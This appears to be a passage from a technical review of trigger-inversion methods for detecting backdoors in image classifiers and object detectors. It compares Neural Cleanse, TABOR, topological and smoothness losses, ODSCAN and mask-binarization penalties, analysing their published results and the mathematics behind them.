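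This gain is surprising for a method designed to penalize overly large triggers. R₄ might explain it, because R₄ is low only if the trigger works by itself, which favours stronger masks. A more mundane possibility is that the size penalty in Neural Cleanse was too heavy in these runs. Guo and colleagues list TABOR's weights for ImageNet but not the weight they gave Neural Cleanse in the main comparison, so it's hard to choose between the two explanations.

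TABOR restored square triggers much better than logo triggers. On GTSRB, its mean F1 was 0.774 for squares and 0.503 for logos. On ImageNet, it was 0.637 for squares and 0.212 for logos, and recall for a logo never exceeded 0.271.

The three models on which F1 fell all have logo triggers. Two are GTSRB models with the logo in the top right corner, where F1 went from 0.556 to 0.443 at 8×8 and from 0.450 to 0.432 at 14×14. On both, TABOR's mask lay entirely on the logo but covered less of it than Neural Cleanse's did. On the third, an ImageNet model with a 20×20 logo in the bottom left corner, TABOR largely failed to locate the trigger, and F1 dropped from 0.239 to 0.018. Neural Cleanse's mask was entirely inside the logo, while less than 5% of TABOR's was. Even so, TABOR identified the right target class for this model, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor.

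A misprint in the preprint creates an apparent fourth decline. For the 40×40 square in the top left corner, the printed F1 is 0.616 for Neural Cleanse and 0.459 for TABOR. But the precision (0.598) and recall (0.033) printed for Neural Cleanse in the same row give an F1 of about 0.06. TABOR therefore gained on this model too, and the correct ImageNet average for Neural Cleanse is 0.082.

The misprint also suggests that the 2020 version's fidelity figures for GTSRB and ImageNet come from the 2019 runs, which used all four penalties. The 2020 version reports an ImageNet average of 0.110 for Neural Cleanse, which is the preprint's average with the wrong value left in, and the other three averages for the two datasets also match the preprint. Yet the 2020 paper describes a simpler method, with R₁ as the only penalty and a pruning step afterwards. If the figures do come from the 2019 runs, nobody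 has published the fidelity of the simpler method on these datasets.

### What the F1 of a mask rewards

A soft mask can be in exactly the right place and still get a low F1. Suppose the recovered mask has the value c on every pixel of the planted trigger and 0 everywhere else. Then

precision = 1, recall = c, F1 = 2c / (1 + c)

A correctly placed mask with c = 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33. A solid square of the right size, shifted left by half its width, scores higher even though it is misplaced. Half of it overlaps the planted square, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

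Multiplying a whole mask by a constant leaves precision unchanged and multiplies recall by that constant. Recall therefore depends on both how much of the trigger the mask covers and how opaque the mask is. For the 20×20 square trigger in the top left corner of the ImageNet pictures, Neural Cleanse had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.068. A mask that matched the square exactly at 6.8% opacity would produce these numbers, but so would a solid patch of 27 of its 400 pixels, which misses most of the trigger's shape.

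TABOR has terms that favour solid masks, R₄ above all, so some of its gain in recall on ImageNet may come from making the mask stronger without placing it any better. Precision doesn't change when the whole mask gets stronger, and it rose from 0.557 to 0.816, so the mask's position must have improved as well. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much each change contributed to the rise in F1.

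Anyone who uses these measures to judge a new penalty should at least report precision and recall separately. Another option is to convert the mask to zeros and ones before measuring overlap, which removes the effect of opacity. The result then depends on the threshold, however, and with a low threshold, a faint mask covering the whole image would get perfect recall.

### Was it the score or the objective?

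The 2020 version adds three datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and two face datasets, LFW and YouTube Faces. Each of the five datasets has 20 backdoored models. Guo and colleagues also add a third method, NC++, which finds triggers exactly as Neural Cleanse does but evaluates them with TABOR's new score.

In this table, a verdict is fully correct if the scan flags only the target class. The last column gives the average ASR of the planted triggers after Guo and colleagues retrained the models on images carrying the recovered triggers.

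| Dataset | Mean F1, Neural Cleanse / TABOR | Fully correct of 20, Neural Cleanse / NC++ / TABOR | ASR after patching (%), Neural Cleanse / NC++ / TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 / 0.680 | 16 / 19 / 20 | 30.3 / 18.7 / 11.2 |
| GTSRB | 0.447 / 0.638 | 1 / 11 / 15 | 75.5 / 45.8 / 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.110 / 0.424 | 2 / 15 / 16 | 89.6 / 39.2 / 5.8 |
| LFW | 0.186 / 0.259 | 16 / 19 / 20 | 47.5 / 16.2 / 8.6 |
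| YouTube Faces | 0.172 / 0.272 | 3 / 17 / 18 | 36.0 / 23.0 / 4.8 |

Neural Cleanse was fully correct on 38 of the 100 models, NC++ on 81 and TABOR on 89. Of TABOR's 51 additional correct verdicts over Neural Cleanse, 43 came with the new score and the mask pruning it requires, and only 8 with the new triggers. By this count, the penalties contributed little to detection.

The remaining verdicts make the penalties look more useful:

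| Verdict on 100 backdoored models | Neural Cleanse | NC++ | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class only | 38 | 81 | 89 |
| Target class and innocent classes | 16 | 1 | 11 |
| Innocent classes only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor missed | 43 | 18 | 0 |

If a backdoor counts as detected whenever the scan flags its target class, Neural Cleanse detected 54, NC++ detected 82 and TABOR detected all 100. The new score therefore added 28 detections, and the new triggers added 18. Half of the backdoors NC++ missed were on GTSRB. However, TABOR wrongly flagged clean classes in 11 models, while NC++ did so in one. Guo and colleagues consider this a good trade because missing a backdoor does more damage than patching a clean class. That seems right for a user who intends to patch the model anyway.

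Guo and colleagues tested only three of the four combinations of trigger type and score, omitting TABOR's triggers with the old mask-size score. We therefore know what the new triggers add with the new score but not with the old one, and the two changes may well depend on each other.

There is much less evidence on false alarms. Guo and colleagues trained one clean model for each of five datasets. Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on two of them, GTSRB and ImageNet, while NC++ and TABOR raised none. But a scanner that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on five of them about one time in twenty. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how TABOR would do on a large collection of clean models with natural triggers.

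Fidelity is also a poor predictor of detection across datasets. Neural Cleanse got 16 of 20 verdicts right on LFW, where its mean F1 was 0.186, but only one right on GTSRB, where its mean F1 was higher at 0.447.

### What the separate penalties did

None of these comparisons tests the penalties one by one, and Guo and colleagues left that ablation to future work. The closest experiment is a sensitivity test in the preprint, on one GTSRB model with an 8×8 square trigger. They ran every combination of two starting values, a hundredfold apart, for each of the six weights, and the restored triggers hardly changed.

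TABOR presents this as a benefit to users, who won't have to tune the weights carefully, and credits the schedule that adjusts the weights during the search. But that schedule multiplies or divides all six weights by the same factor, so it can correct their overall level but not their proportions. If one penalty can become a hundred times weaker relative to another with almost no effect on the trigger, perhaps neither penalty had much effect on that model. A plain white square on a traffic sign is an easy case, and the penalties might matter more on ImageNet.

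Other tests in the preprint used only one or two models each. When a model had two backdoors aimed at different classes, TABOR found both of them on GTSRB and ImageNet, while Neural Cleanse flagged only wrong classes on ImageNet. When two triggers targeted the same class, each method recovered only one. After Guo and colleagues patched that one and scanned again, TABOR found the second trigger on GTSRB but not on ImageNet, and Neural Cleanse found it on neither. Both methods gave the same verdicts on deeper networks as on shallow ones.

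The TABOR paper also tests a different attack, called Trojan Attack, on a face recognizer. The attacker designs the trigger's colours to activate particular neurons, so the pattern is more complicated than a square or a logo. TABOR and Neural Cleanse both flagged the right class and no others, but they restored the trigger less faithfully than the BadNets triggers.

### Patching with the recovered trigger

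TABOR's advantage looks largest in the ASR after patching. Averaged over the five datasets, this ASR is about 56% for Neural Cleanse, 29% for NC++ and 6% for TABOR. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to TABOR detecting more backdoors and to retraining on a more faithful trigger, which removes the backdoor more completely.

The first reason explains much of NC++'s average ASR on GTSRB. A user has no reason to patch a model that passed the scan, so a missed backdoor presumably keeps its original ASR of nearly 100%. NC++ missed 9 of the 20 GTSRB backdoors, which alone would put the average at about 45%, and the reported average is 45.8%. Subtracting the missed models' contribution gives a rough ASR for the models NC++ found. TABOR missed none, so its reported averages need no correction.

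| Dataset | NC++, detected models only (estimate, %) | TABOR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| GTSRB | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 19.0 | 5.8 |
| LFW | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| YouTube Faces | 14.5 | 4.8 |

On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse's less faithful triggers worked just as well for patching once the scan had found the backdoor. TABOR's more faithful triggers seem to have helped a little on MNIST and LFW and considerably on ImageNet and YouTube Faces. This comparison is inexact because the models that NC++ missed may also have been harder to patch, and TABOR's averages would then include them while the NC++ estimates leave them out.

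The effect of patching on clean-image accuracy is less clear. The 2020 paper reports a "classification accuracy" after patching of between 91.1% and 94.8% for TABOR, but one passage defines this as accuracy on images that carry the trigger and another as accuracy on natural images. In most cases this figure and the ASR add up to roughly 100%, which fits the first definition, since an image with the trigger is usually classified as either its true class or the target class. If the first definition is correct, the table doesn't report accuracy on clean images.

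### Independent tests

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. They ran TABOR and Neural Cleanse against eight attacks, with ten backdoored models per attack. Their reported results are mainly for CIFAR10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. In the recovery test, the planted trigger was an opaque 3×3-pixel patch.

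The table shows the average anomaly index of the true target class (the threshold is 2) and the Jaccard similarity of the recovered and planted masks, which is the number of pixels they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For binary masks, a Jaccard similarity J corresponds to an F1 of 2J/(1 + J), so 0.70 corresponds to 0.82.

| Attack | Anomaly index, Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, TABOR | Jaccard, Neural Cleanse | Jaccard, TABOR |
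|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 | 2.49 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Trigger made to look like a reflection | 2.48 | 2.32 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Patch at a random position | 2.44 | 2.15 | undefined | undefined |
| Latent Backdoor, built to survive fine-tuning | 2.12 | 2.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Backdoor hidden in the model's internal features | 2.67 | 2.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
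| Extra module attached to the network | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trigger and model optimized together | 1.66 | 1.89 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The two methods are nearly indistinguishable. Both have an average index above the threshold of 2 for the same six attacks and below it for the same two. Among those six, TABOR's index is higher only for BadNets, and no difference exceeds 0.29, while the standard deviations range from 0.20 to 0.77. TABOR's average for the Latent Backdoor is only 2.01, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so TABOR probably misses about half of the models with that backdoor.

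Neural Cleanse also does far better in Pang and colleagues' tests than in Guo and colleagues' tests. Pang and colleagues measured an average index of 3.08 on BadNets models, whereas Guo and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed most of the BadNets backdoors on GTSRB and ImageNet. The tests differ in dataset, network and trigger size, and a method that looks for small masks can easily find a 3×3 patch. Still, part of TABOR's reported advantage may come from a weak baseline.

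The advantage may also disappear because Pang and colleagues seem to have tested only TABOR's new loss and kept the original mask-size score. They describe TABOR as Neural Cleanse with a new regularizer and say that, like Neural Cleanse, it looks for an abnormally small perturbation. If so, they ran the combination that Guo and colleagues left out, and found that the penalties alone made no difference to detection. This would agree with NC++, where most of the additional correct verdicts came from the score. Pang and colleagues used the same weights as TrojanVision's defaults, so R₃ played no part in their results.

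On the restoration measure, TABOR's recovered trigger overlaps the planted one more than Neural Cleanse's does for BadNets, less for Trojan Attack and the reflection trigger, and equally in the other four cases where the measure applies. These differences are smaller than they look, because every nonzero value for the two methods matches, to two decimals, a possible score for an eight-pixel mask against the nine-pixel trigger. An increase from 0.55 to 0.70 would then mean sharing seven pixels instead of six. Pang and colleagues say their results are averages over ten models, but averages would be unlikely to match these values exactly, so the overlaps may come from a single model per attack.

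An earlier version of *TROJANZOO* (Pang et al., December 2020) draws a more general conclusion from the imperfect overlaps. It argues that an attacker who trains a model on one trigger in effect plants a distribution of related triggers, and that inversion tends to return another trigger from that distribution. If so, a recovered trigger with a low F1 may still activate the backdoor, even though it isn't the patch the attacker used.

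The two groups agree only that TABOR is slower than Neural Cleanse. Guo and colleagues found it two to three times slower at restoring triggers, though it usually finished within a couple of hours. Pang and colleagues measured 70 minutes per model for TABOR and 30 for Neural Cleanse.

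## Keeping the trigger in one piece: smoothness and topological losses

If the search keeps returning separate specks, a natural remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring mask values. TABOR's R₂ adds up the squares of these differences. Total variation adds up their absolute values:

TV(M) = Σ |Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁| + Σ |Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ|

*Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) lists total variation among the possible regularizers for trigger inversion, as one that encourages smooth solutions. The two sums differ only on soft masks. They are equal on a mask of zeros and ones, so in the three-mask example total variation is also 24 for the solid square and 144 for the 36 isolated pixels.

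### Edges and faint specks

R₂ favours blurred edges, but total variation adds 1 for a drop from 1 to 0, however many steps the drop takes. It therefore doesn't penalise a sharp edge more than a gradual ramp, and it doesn't sharpen an edge that something else in the loss has already blurred.

The choice between R₂ and total variation matters more for faint specks. If 360 separate pixels each have a mask value of 0.1, they add up to 36, the same as the solid 6×6 square. Their R₂ is 14.4, lower than the square's 24, so R₂ steers the search towards the specks. Their total variation is 144, compared with 24 for the square. Like the L1 norm, total variation has an equally strong gradient for small and large differences, so it can remove a faint speck completely. This makes it the better choice when recovered masks look like faint noise.

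The total variation penalty can still blur a trigger by removing its fine detail. A solid k×k square has a total variation of 4k and a mask sum of k², so the penalty per unit of mask is 4/k, or 0.67 for a 6×6 square and 4 for a single pixel. For a line one pixel wide, it is slightly more than 2. As the penalty's weight increases, thin strokes therefore fade before solid blocks do, which is a problem if the trigger is a logo or an outline. Corners can also disappear, because removing a corner pixel from a solid square leaves the total variation unchanged and slightly reduces the size penalty.

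Some implementations labelled Neural Cleanse now include total variation as well. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) uses one such version to test whether defences can catch a new attack. Its weights are 1.0 for the cross-entropy, 0.02 for the mask's L1 norm and 0.001 for its total variation. If both mask terms are plain sums, the solid 6×6 square and the 36 isolated pixels each add 0.72 to the loss for size, but the square adds 0.024 for total variation and the isolated pixels add 0.144. The cross-entropy rises by about the same amount as this gap of 0.12 when the model's confidence in the target class drops from 99% to 88%, so the total variation term has some influence but not much. The search also stops as soon as the average confidence reaches 99%, possibly before the penalties have finished shrinking the mask. Results reported for "Neural Cleanse" in two papers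 may therefore come from different searches.

### Counting the pieces

A smoothness penalty encourages a one-piece trigger only indirectly. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) penalizes the number of pieces itself. In a soft mask, that number depends on the threshold, so the same mask may have one piece at 0.5 and six at 0.2. The method therefore uses persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks how the pieces change over all thresholds.

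The mask is like a landscape under water, with each pixel's mask value as its height. As the water level sinks from 1 to 0, a new island appears at each peak, and the level at which it appears is its birth. When two islands meet, the one with the lower peak dies, and the level at which they meet is its death. An island's lifetime is its birth minus its death, so a tall, isolated speck has a long lifetime and a small bump on the side of a larger hill has a short one.

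The topological loss is the sum of the squared lifetimes of all the islands except the most persistent one:

L_topo = Σ (birth − death)²

Suppose a mask has peaks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which merge at 0.1. The island with the 0.9 peak has the longest lifetime, so the loss excludes it. The other two have lifetimes of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29.

Each birth is the mask value at a peak, and each death is the mask value at the pass where two islands meet. The loss therefore depends on particular pixels, and gradient descent can lower the peaks and raise the passes. Suppose the three peaks lie in a row with a single pixel of 0.1 between neighbours. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the 0.6 peak to 0.5 and raises the pass beside it to 0.2. The 0.3 peak falls to 0.26 and its pass rises to 0.14. The lifetimes are now 0.3 and 0.12, and the loss is about 0.10.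 If this continues, each extra piece either disappears or merges with the main one.

Unlike the two smoothness terms, this loss is zero for any single solid piece, whatever its size or outline. It therefore doesn't favor blurred edges over the hard edges of a star, a ring or a jagged blob. But it is also zero for two distant patches joined by a solid line one pixel wide, and for the faint veil over the whole picture, because each is a single piece.

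Hu and colleagues close the second gap with another regularizer, which adds the mask's average value to its horizontal and vertical spread. They compute the spread by treating the mask as a probability distribution over the image and taking its standard deviation in each direction. The spread is about 1.7 pixels each way for a 6×6 square and 9.2 for a uniform veil on a 32×32 image. Neither smoothness term penalizes the veil. The spread term is itself a prior in favour of compact triggers, which matters when interpreting the ablation of the topological loss.

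### Searching without a target class

Instead of aiming each search at one class, Hu and colleagues minimize the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, so the search can end in any other class. The risk is that it ends in the nearest one and never reaches the attacker's. They therefore search several times, and from the second round on they add a diversity loss:

L_div = −Σⱼ ‖M ⊙ Δ − Mⱼ ⊙ Δⱼ‖₂

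where Mⱼ and Δⱼ are the mask and pattern from earlier round j. The minus sign lowers the loss when the new trigger is far from the old ones. In all their experiments they run three rounds, with a weight of 1 on the diversity loss and 10 on the topological loss.

The distance is measured between images of the triggers, not between the classes they lead to. Moving a white 6×6 square in one colour channel to an empty part of the image gives a distance of √72, or about 8.5, even if the trigger still sends images to the same wrong class. Turning the square black in place gives only 6. Larger and brighter triggers also score better on diversity, which works against the size penalty.

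It is unclear how much computation this saves. The main text presents the method as a way to avoid trying every possible target class, but the appendix describes three triggers for each of the model's K output classes, or 3K in all. These may be the classes of the clean starting images rather than the target classes, but the number of searches would still grow with the number of classes, as it does in Neural Cleanse.

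### Better triggers or a better judge?

Hu and colleagues train a small neural network to classify models as clean or backdoored, using models already labelled as one or the other. For each recovered trigger, the network receives the label-flipping and diversity losses, the trigger's size, position and spread, and the topological loss with the number and sizes of the trigger's pieces. It processes each trigger separately, averages the results and outputs one score for the model. The classifier therefore uses as evidence any scatter that remains after the search has penalized it.

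They tested the method on two synthetic collections of 200 models each, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR10. Half the models in each collection were backdoored with square triggers. They also used the first four rounds of TrojAI, which have 1,000 to 1,104 models each. TrojAI's triggers include polygons and, from the second round, colour filters over the whole image. For the filters, they searched separately for a colour transformation, because a one-piece mask would make no sense there.

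They report the AUC, which is the probability that a method ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). Their method scored 0.88 on MNIST, 0.91 on CIFAR10 and between 0.87 and 0.92 on the TrojAI rounds. TABOR scored 0.65 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR10, and fell from 0.71 in the first TrojAI round to 0.52 in the fourth. Neural Cleanse never exceeded 0.63 on TrojAI.

Much of this lead comes from the trained classifier. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with the outlier test based on the median absolute deviation, their AUC on the fourth round dropped from 0.92 to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse and 0.52 for TABOR. They acknowledge that no method did well under these conditions and that access to labelled models explains part of their advantage. Similarly, in TABOR's evaluation, more of the gain in correct verdicts came from the new score than from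 the new triggers.

The ablation, also on the fourth round, shows the AUC for different numbers of labelled models:

| Labelled models | All losses | Without topological loss | Without diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Removing the topological loss lowers the score by 0.03 to 0.06. Most of these drops are no larger than the standard deviations, which run from 0.02 to 0.06, but the score falls in every comparison, so the loss probably helps a little. All the comparisons kept the spread penalty, and the topological loss might have made more difference without it. Increasing the number of labelled models from 25 to 800 raises the score by 0.15, more than either loss does.

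The diversity column is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hu and colleagues ran one search instead of three in that test, which removed two attempts as well as the diversity loss. With two searches, the AUC was 0.89. Running three searches from different random starting points without the diversity loss would have shown whether the loss itself is needed.

They also compare their accuracy with that of K-Arm, a scanner from the same period. As Reese and colleagues describe it, K-Arm allocates the next few optimization steps to one class's search, based on how small the trigger is and how fast it is shrinking. K-Arm's accuracy on the four rounds was 0.90, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.89, compared with 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 for the topological method. The test procedures differed slightly, but a topological loss was evidently not the only way to reach this accuracy.

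Hu and colleagues give only visual evidence of fidelity. They show recovered triggers that look more compact than those of Neural Cleanse, ABS and TABOR, but a compact trigger can still be in the wrong place. They report no precision, recall or other measure of overlap with the planted trigger, although they could have measured it at least on the synthetic models, whose square triggers they planted themselves. They also report that the search needed fewer iterations with the topological loss, taking about 30 to find a reasonable trigger compared with about 50 without it.

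### Allowing only certain shapes

A stricter option is to make scattered masks impossible. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this for object detectors, models that draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label each one. A backdoor can make a detector mislabel an object, miss it or detect one that isn't there.

Cheng and colleagues wanted exact shapes because some attackers train the model to respond to one precise patch and ignore approximations. In one TrojAI object detector, the trigger was a grey triangle. Even when given the correct position, size and target class, Neural Cleanse returned a patch that didn't look like the triangle and had a very low ASR. ODSCAN recovered a close copy of the triangle that worked on every validation image.

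ODSCAN confines the trigger to a small square window and multiplies the usual free mask by a second one that describes a polygon. Four straight lines, one at each corner of the window, cut off whatever lies outside the polygon. Two numbers fix the position of each line, so eight numbers define the whole outline. A yes-or-no test of which side of a line a pixel is on would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so Cheng and colleagues use

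H(v) = tanh(γv)/2 + 0.5

where v is positive on the side to keep and negative on the other. With γ = 10, a v of 0.2 gives 0.98 and a v of −0.2 gives 0.02. A larger γ makes the edge sharper. The polygon mask is the product of the four values.

The polygon is a square trimmed by four straight cuts, so it can have up to eight sides but no dents or holes. The free mask can add dents and holes by switching off pixels inside the polygon. Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN also recovered a hollow circle and a small traffic sign, both with an ASR of 100%, although they gave ODSCAN the correct target class in these tests.

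They tested the restriction on 12 clean and 12 backdoored detectors. With polygons ODSCAN found 11 of the 12 backdoors, and with only the square window it found 6. It raised one false alarm either way, so accuracy fell from 91.7% to 70.8%. The size of the window mattered even more:

| Window width, share of image width | Backdoors found, of 12 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | 83.3% |
| 6% | 11 | 91.7% |
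| 12% | 5 | 66.7% |
| 25% | 3 | 62.5% |

The planted triggers were usually 5% to 10% of the image width, so the best window is one that roughly fits them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size would have to try several windows, each adding another chance of a false alarm. The polygon outline also suits TrojAI, whose triggers were polygons. Reese and colleagues defend the restriction to patches by arguing that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily change the entire scene.

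In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested ODSCAN on attacks in which one trigger affects every object in the scene. It flagged none of their 216 backdoored detectors, and raising the number of optimization steps from 30 to 100 didn't help. They attribute this to ODSCAN's assumptions that the trigger acts locally, that it turns one particular class into another, and that the patch has a single colour, which rules out a chessboard pattern.

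The shape restriction may not be the main cause. In the published formula, each pixel of the patch can have its own colour, so the single-colour limit may come from the code they ran. Cheng and colleagues had also tested one of the same attacks, which relabels all objects as the target class, and reported 95% to 100% accuracy on three kinds of detector. The two groups used different datasets, and the 2026 models varied more in trigger pattern, size and placement.

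### Triggers made of several parts

All of these methods assume that the attacker planted one patch. Suppose the real trigger is a pair of solid patches in opposite corners, and the model reacts only when both are present. The correct mask has a topological loss of 1, which Hu and colleagues multiply by 10, while their label-flipping loss is a probability and can't exceed 1. So in the first round, before the diversity loss is added, the correct trigger has a higher total loss than one of its patches alone, even though a single patch flips no labels. The search might still connect the two patches with a thin strip, or fade both until the penalty is small enough (at a mask value of 0.3, the weighted penalty is 0.9). Either result would differ from the planted trigger. ODSCAN's window could not contain both patches.

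If either patch alone can activate the backdoor, the damage is smaller. The search can return one of two equal-sized patches and still identify the correct target class. The recovered trigger then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

Total variation penalises such triggers less because it depends on the length of the outline and not on the number of pieces. Two solid 3×6 patches have a total variation of 36, compared with 24 for a single 6×6 square. The usual mask and pattern can also represent such triggers. According to *InverTune* (2025), a defence for models that match images with text, a mask-and-pattern search can reconstruct triggers spread over several places and even changes to the whole image.

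Scatter can also be useful evidence of whether a model is backdoored. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) applies inversion to encoders, networks that turn images into lists of features and have no classes. The planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. Triggers recovered from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels and clustered towards that corner, while those from clean encoders spread over almost the entire image. A penalty strong enough to force both into one piece would shrink the difference in position and spread, so deciding whether an encoder is backdoored would depend more on trigger size.

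## Making the mask on or off

The uniform veil from the three-mask example is smooth and in one piece, so neither the smoothness terms nor the topological loss penalizes it. But a sticker hides each pixel completely or not at all, so a mask full of small values can't match it, however well the mask is placed.

### Where the small values come from

Stamping changes a pixel of brightness x by M(Δ − x). The search chooses both M and Δ, so it can produce the same change in many ways. Suppose a mid-grey pixel, with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, has to become 0.05 brighter. A solid mask with Δ = 0.55 does this, and so does a mask value of 0.1 with Δ = 1. The size penalty is 1 for the first option and 0.1 for the second, and the colour costs nothing. The cheapest way to make a small change is therefore an extreme colour at low strength. (This is exact only for a single photograph.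 Over many photographs, a solid pixel gives all of them the same colour and a faint one doesn't.)

The size penalty is the same for ten pixels with a mask value of 0.1 as for one pixel with a value of 1, so which option has the lower loss depends on the cross-entropy. If the first tenth of a pixel's change raises the target class's probability more than the last tenth does, spreading the change over many pixels gives a lower loss.

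Multiplying the mask by the pattern also makes the search harder. The gradient for the colour contains the factor M, and the gradient for the mask contains Δ − x. Where the mask is 0.02, the colour's gradient is a fiftieth of what it would be under a solid mask, so a wrong colour hardly improves. As long as the colour is wrong, enlarging the mask doesn't reduce the loss. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each variable, partly offset this. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute to this coupling both the local optima in which Neural Cleanse gets stuck and the large triggers that still have a low ASR.

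### Deleting the faint pixels

Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, looking for a natural trigger that turns aeroplanes into dogs. A large share of the mask values were between 0 and 0.1, which leaves at least 90% of the original pixel in place. The trigger they examined changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and had an ASR of 66% on test pictures of aeroplanes. They then set the smallest mask values to zero, a few at a time, and the ASR began to fall quickly once about 150 pixels were left. Most of the faint pixels in this trigger were therefore unnecessary, but many of the last 150 were needed even though their mask values were still small.

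The same test on every pair of CIFAR-10 classes gave a clearer result. Tao and colleagues cut each Neural Cleanse trigger down to the number of pixels their own method needed for that pair. The average ASR fell from 65.5% to 39.8%, and in the worst case, aeroplane to horse, the ASR was only 7.3% after the cut.

How much the faint pixels matter depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the same cut lowered the average ASR only from 76.6% to 75.9%, perhaps because a few pixels are enough to draw a digit. On ImageNet, cutting a trigger that made the model classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos from about 27,000 pixels to 822 lowered its ASR by only 6 points, but that ASR had been only 28% before the cut. A defender can't tell in advance whether the faint pixels are noise, so they should measure the ASR again after deleting them.

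Faint triggers are also fragile. Most of the ImageNet triggers from Neural Cleanse had an ASR near zero after the picture was rescaled to 96% of its size or rotated by 2 degrees. Including small random rescalings and rotations in the search raised the ASR considerably. Averaged over a range of such changes for four target classes, it was 35.6% for Neural Cleanse and 47.5% for Tao and colleagues' method.

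### Rounding and steepening

The least invasive remedy is to round the mask after the search, setting values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. The ABS scanner looks for neurons that a backdoor may have compromised and uses them to guide its search. According to Tao and colleagues' study of normally trained models, it sets its mask values to 0 or 1 with a preset threshold.

The weakness of rounding is that it produces a mask the search never tested. Suppose the recovered mask is 0.4 on every pixel of the planted patch and 0 elsewhere. A threshold of 0.5 erases the mask, while a threshold of 0.3 makes it match the patch exactly. Even then, rounding raises the mask values from 0.4 to 1, so the colours appear at 2.5 times the strength the search tested. It makes sense to let the search readjust the colours with the rounded mask fixed before measuring the ASR.

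A steeper curve builds the rounding into the search. The search adjusts a hidden number a between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the mask value is

m = σ(k(a − 0.5)), with σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) uses this curve for masks that prune a backdoored network, and proves that the mask approaches a hard threshold at 0.5 as k grows. The mask value lies between 0.05 and 0.95 for 59% of the range of a when k = 10, and for only 12% when k = 50. Cheng and colleagues use a similar curve for the edges of their polygons.

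Faint mask values become harder to reach but are still possible. At k = 50, a hidden value of 0.456 gives a mask value of 0.1, and nothing in the loss pushes the search away from it.

### An explicit penalty

A penalty on intermediate values does discourage it. The simplest one is

B(M) = Σ M(1 − M)

Each pixel adds 0 to B(M) if its mask value is 0 or 1, and a maximum of 0.25 if its value is 0.5. Of the three example masks with equal L1 norm, the solid square and the isolated pixels both score 0, while the veil scores about 34.7. This lets B(M) distinguish the veil from the square, which the roughness term R₂ can't do. But B(M) can't distinguish the square from the isolated pixels, so a loss that uses it still needs a term that penalizes scatter.

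B(M) expands to the sum of the mask's entries minus the sum of their squares. Subtracting the squares favours a concentrated mask, which is the opposite of what TABOR's elastic net does.

The penalty needs enough weight to do its job. Its gradient lowers mask values below 0.5 and raises those above, but the size penalty lowers all of them. With weight λ on the size and μ on B(M), the two penalties together raise a mask value only if it is above

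½ + λ / (2μ)

If μ equals λ, this point is 1, so the two penalties together never make a pixel more solid, and B(M) only makes faint pixels fade faster. If μ is five times λ, the point is 0.6.

B(M) also conflicts with R₂ at the edges of a trigger. Replacing a sharp edge with one that drops from 1 to 0 in four equal steps lowers R₂ by 0.75, but the three intermediate pixels add 0.625 to B(M). Ignoring size penalties, the sharp edge has the lower total only if the weight of B(M) is more than 1.2 times that of R₂.

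Neither the Neural Cleanse objective nor TABOR's has a term of this kind. Hu and colleagues first define the mask as zeros and ones, then allow values in between to make the optimization easier, but their loss has no term that pushes them back to zero or one. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which also searches for triggers such as colour filters and warped images, constrains the size of the mask and the visible change to the picture, but has no constraint specifically on intermediate values. The figures for Σ M(1 − M) therefore illustrate what such a penalty would do and don't come from a test on backdoored models.

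### Lowering the temperature

The strictest of these remedies steepens the curve during the search until almost no intermediate values are left. The mask value is now σ(w/T), where w can be any number and T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T has the same effect as multiplying by a large k.

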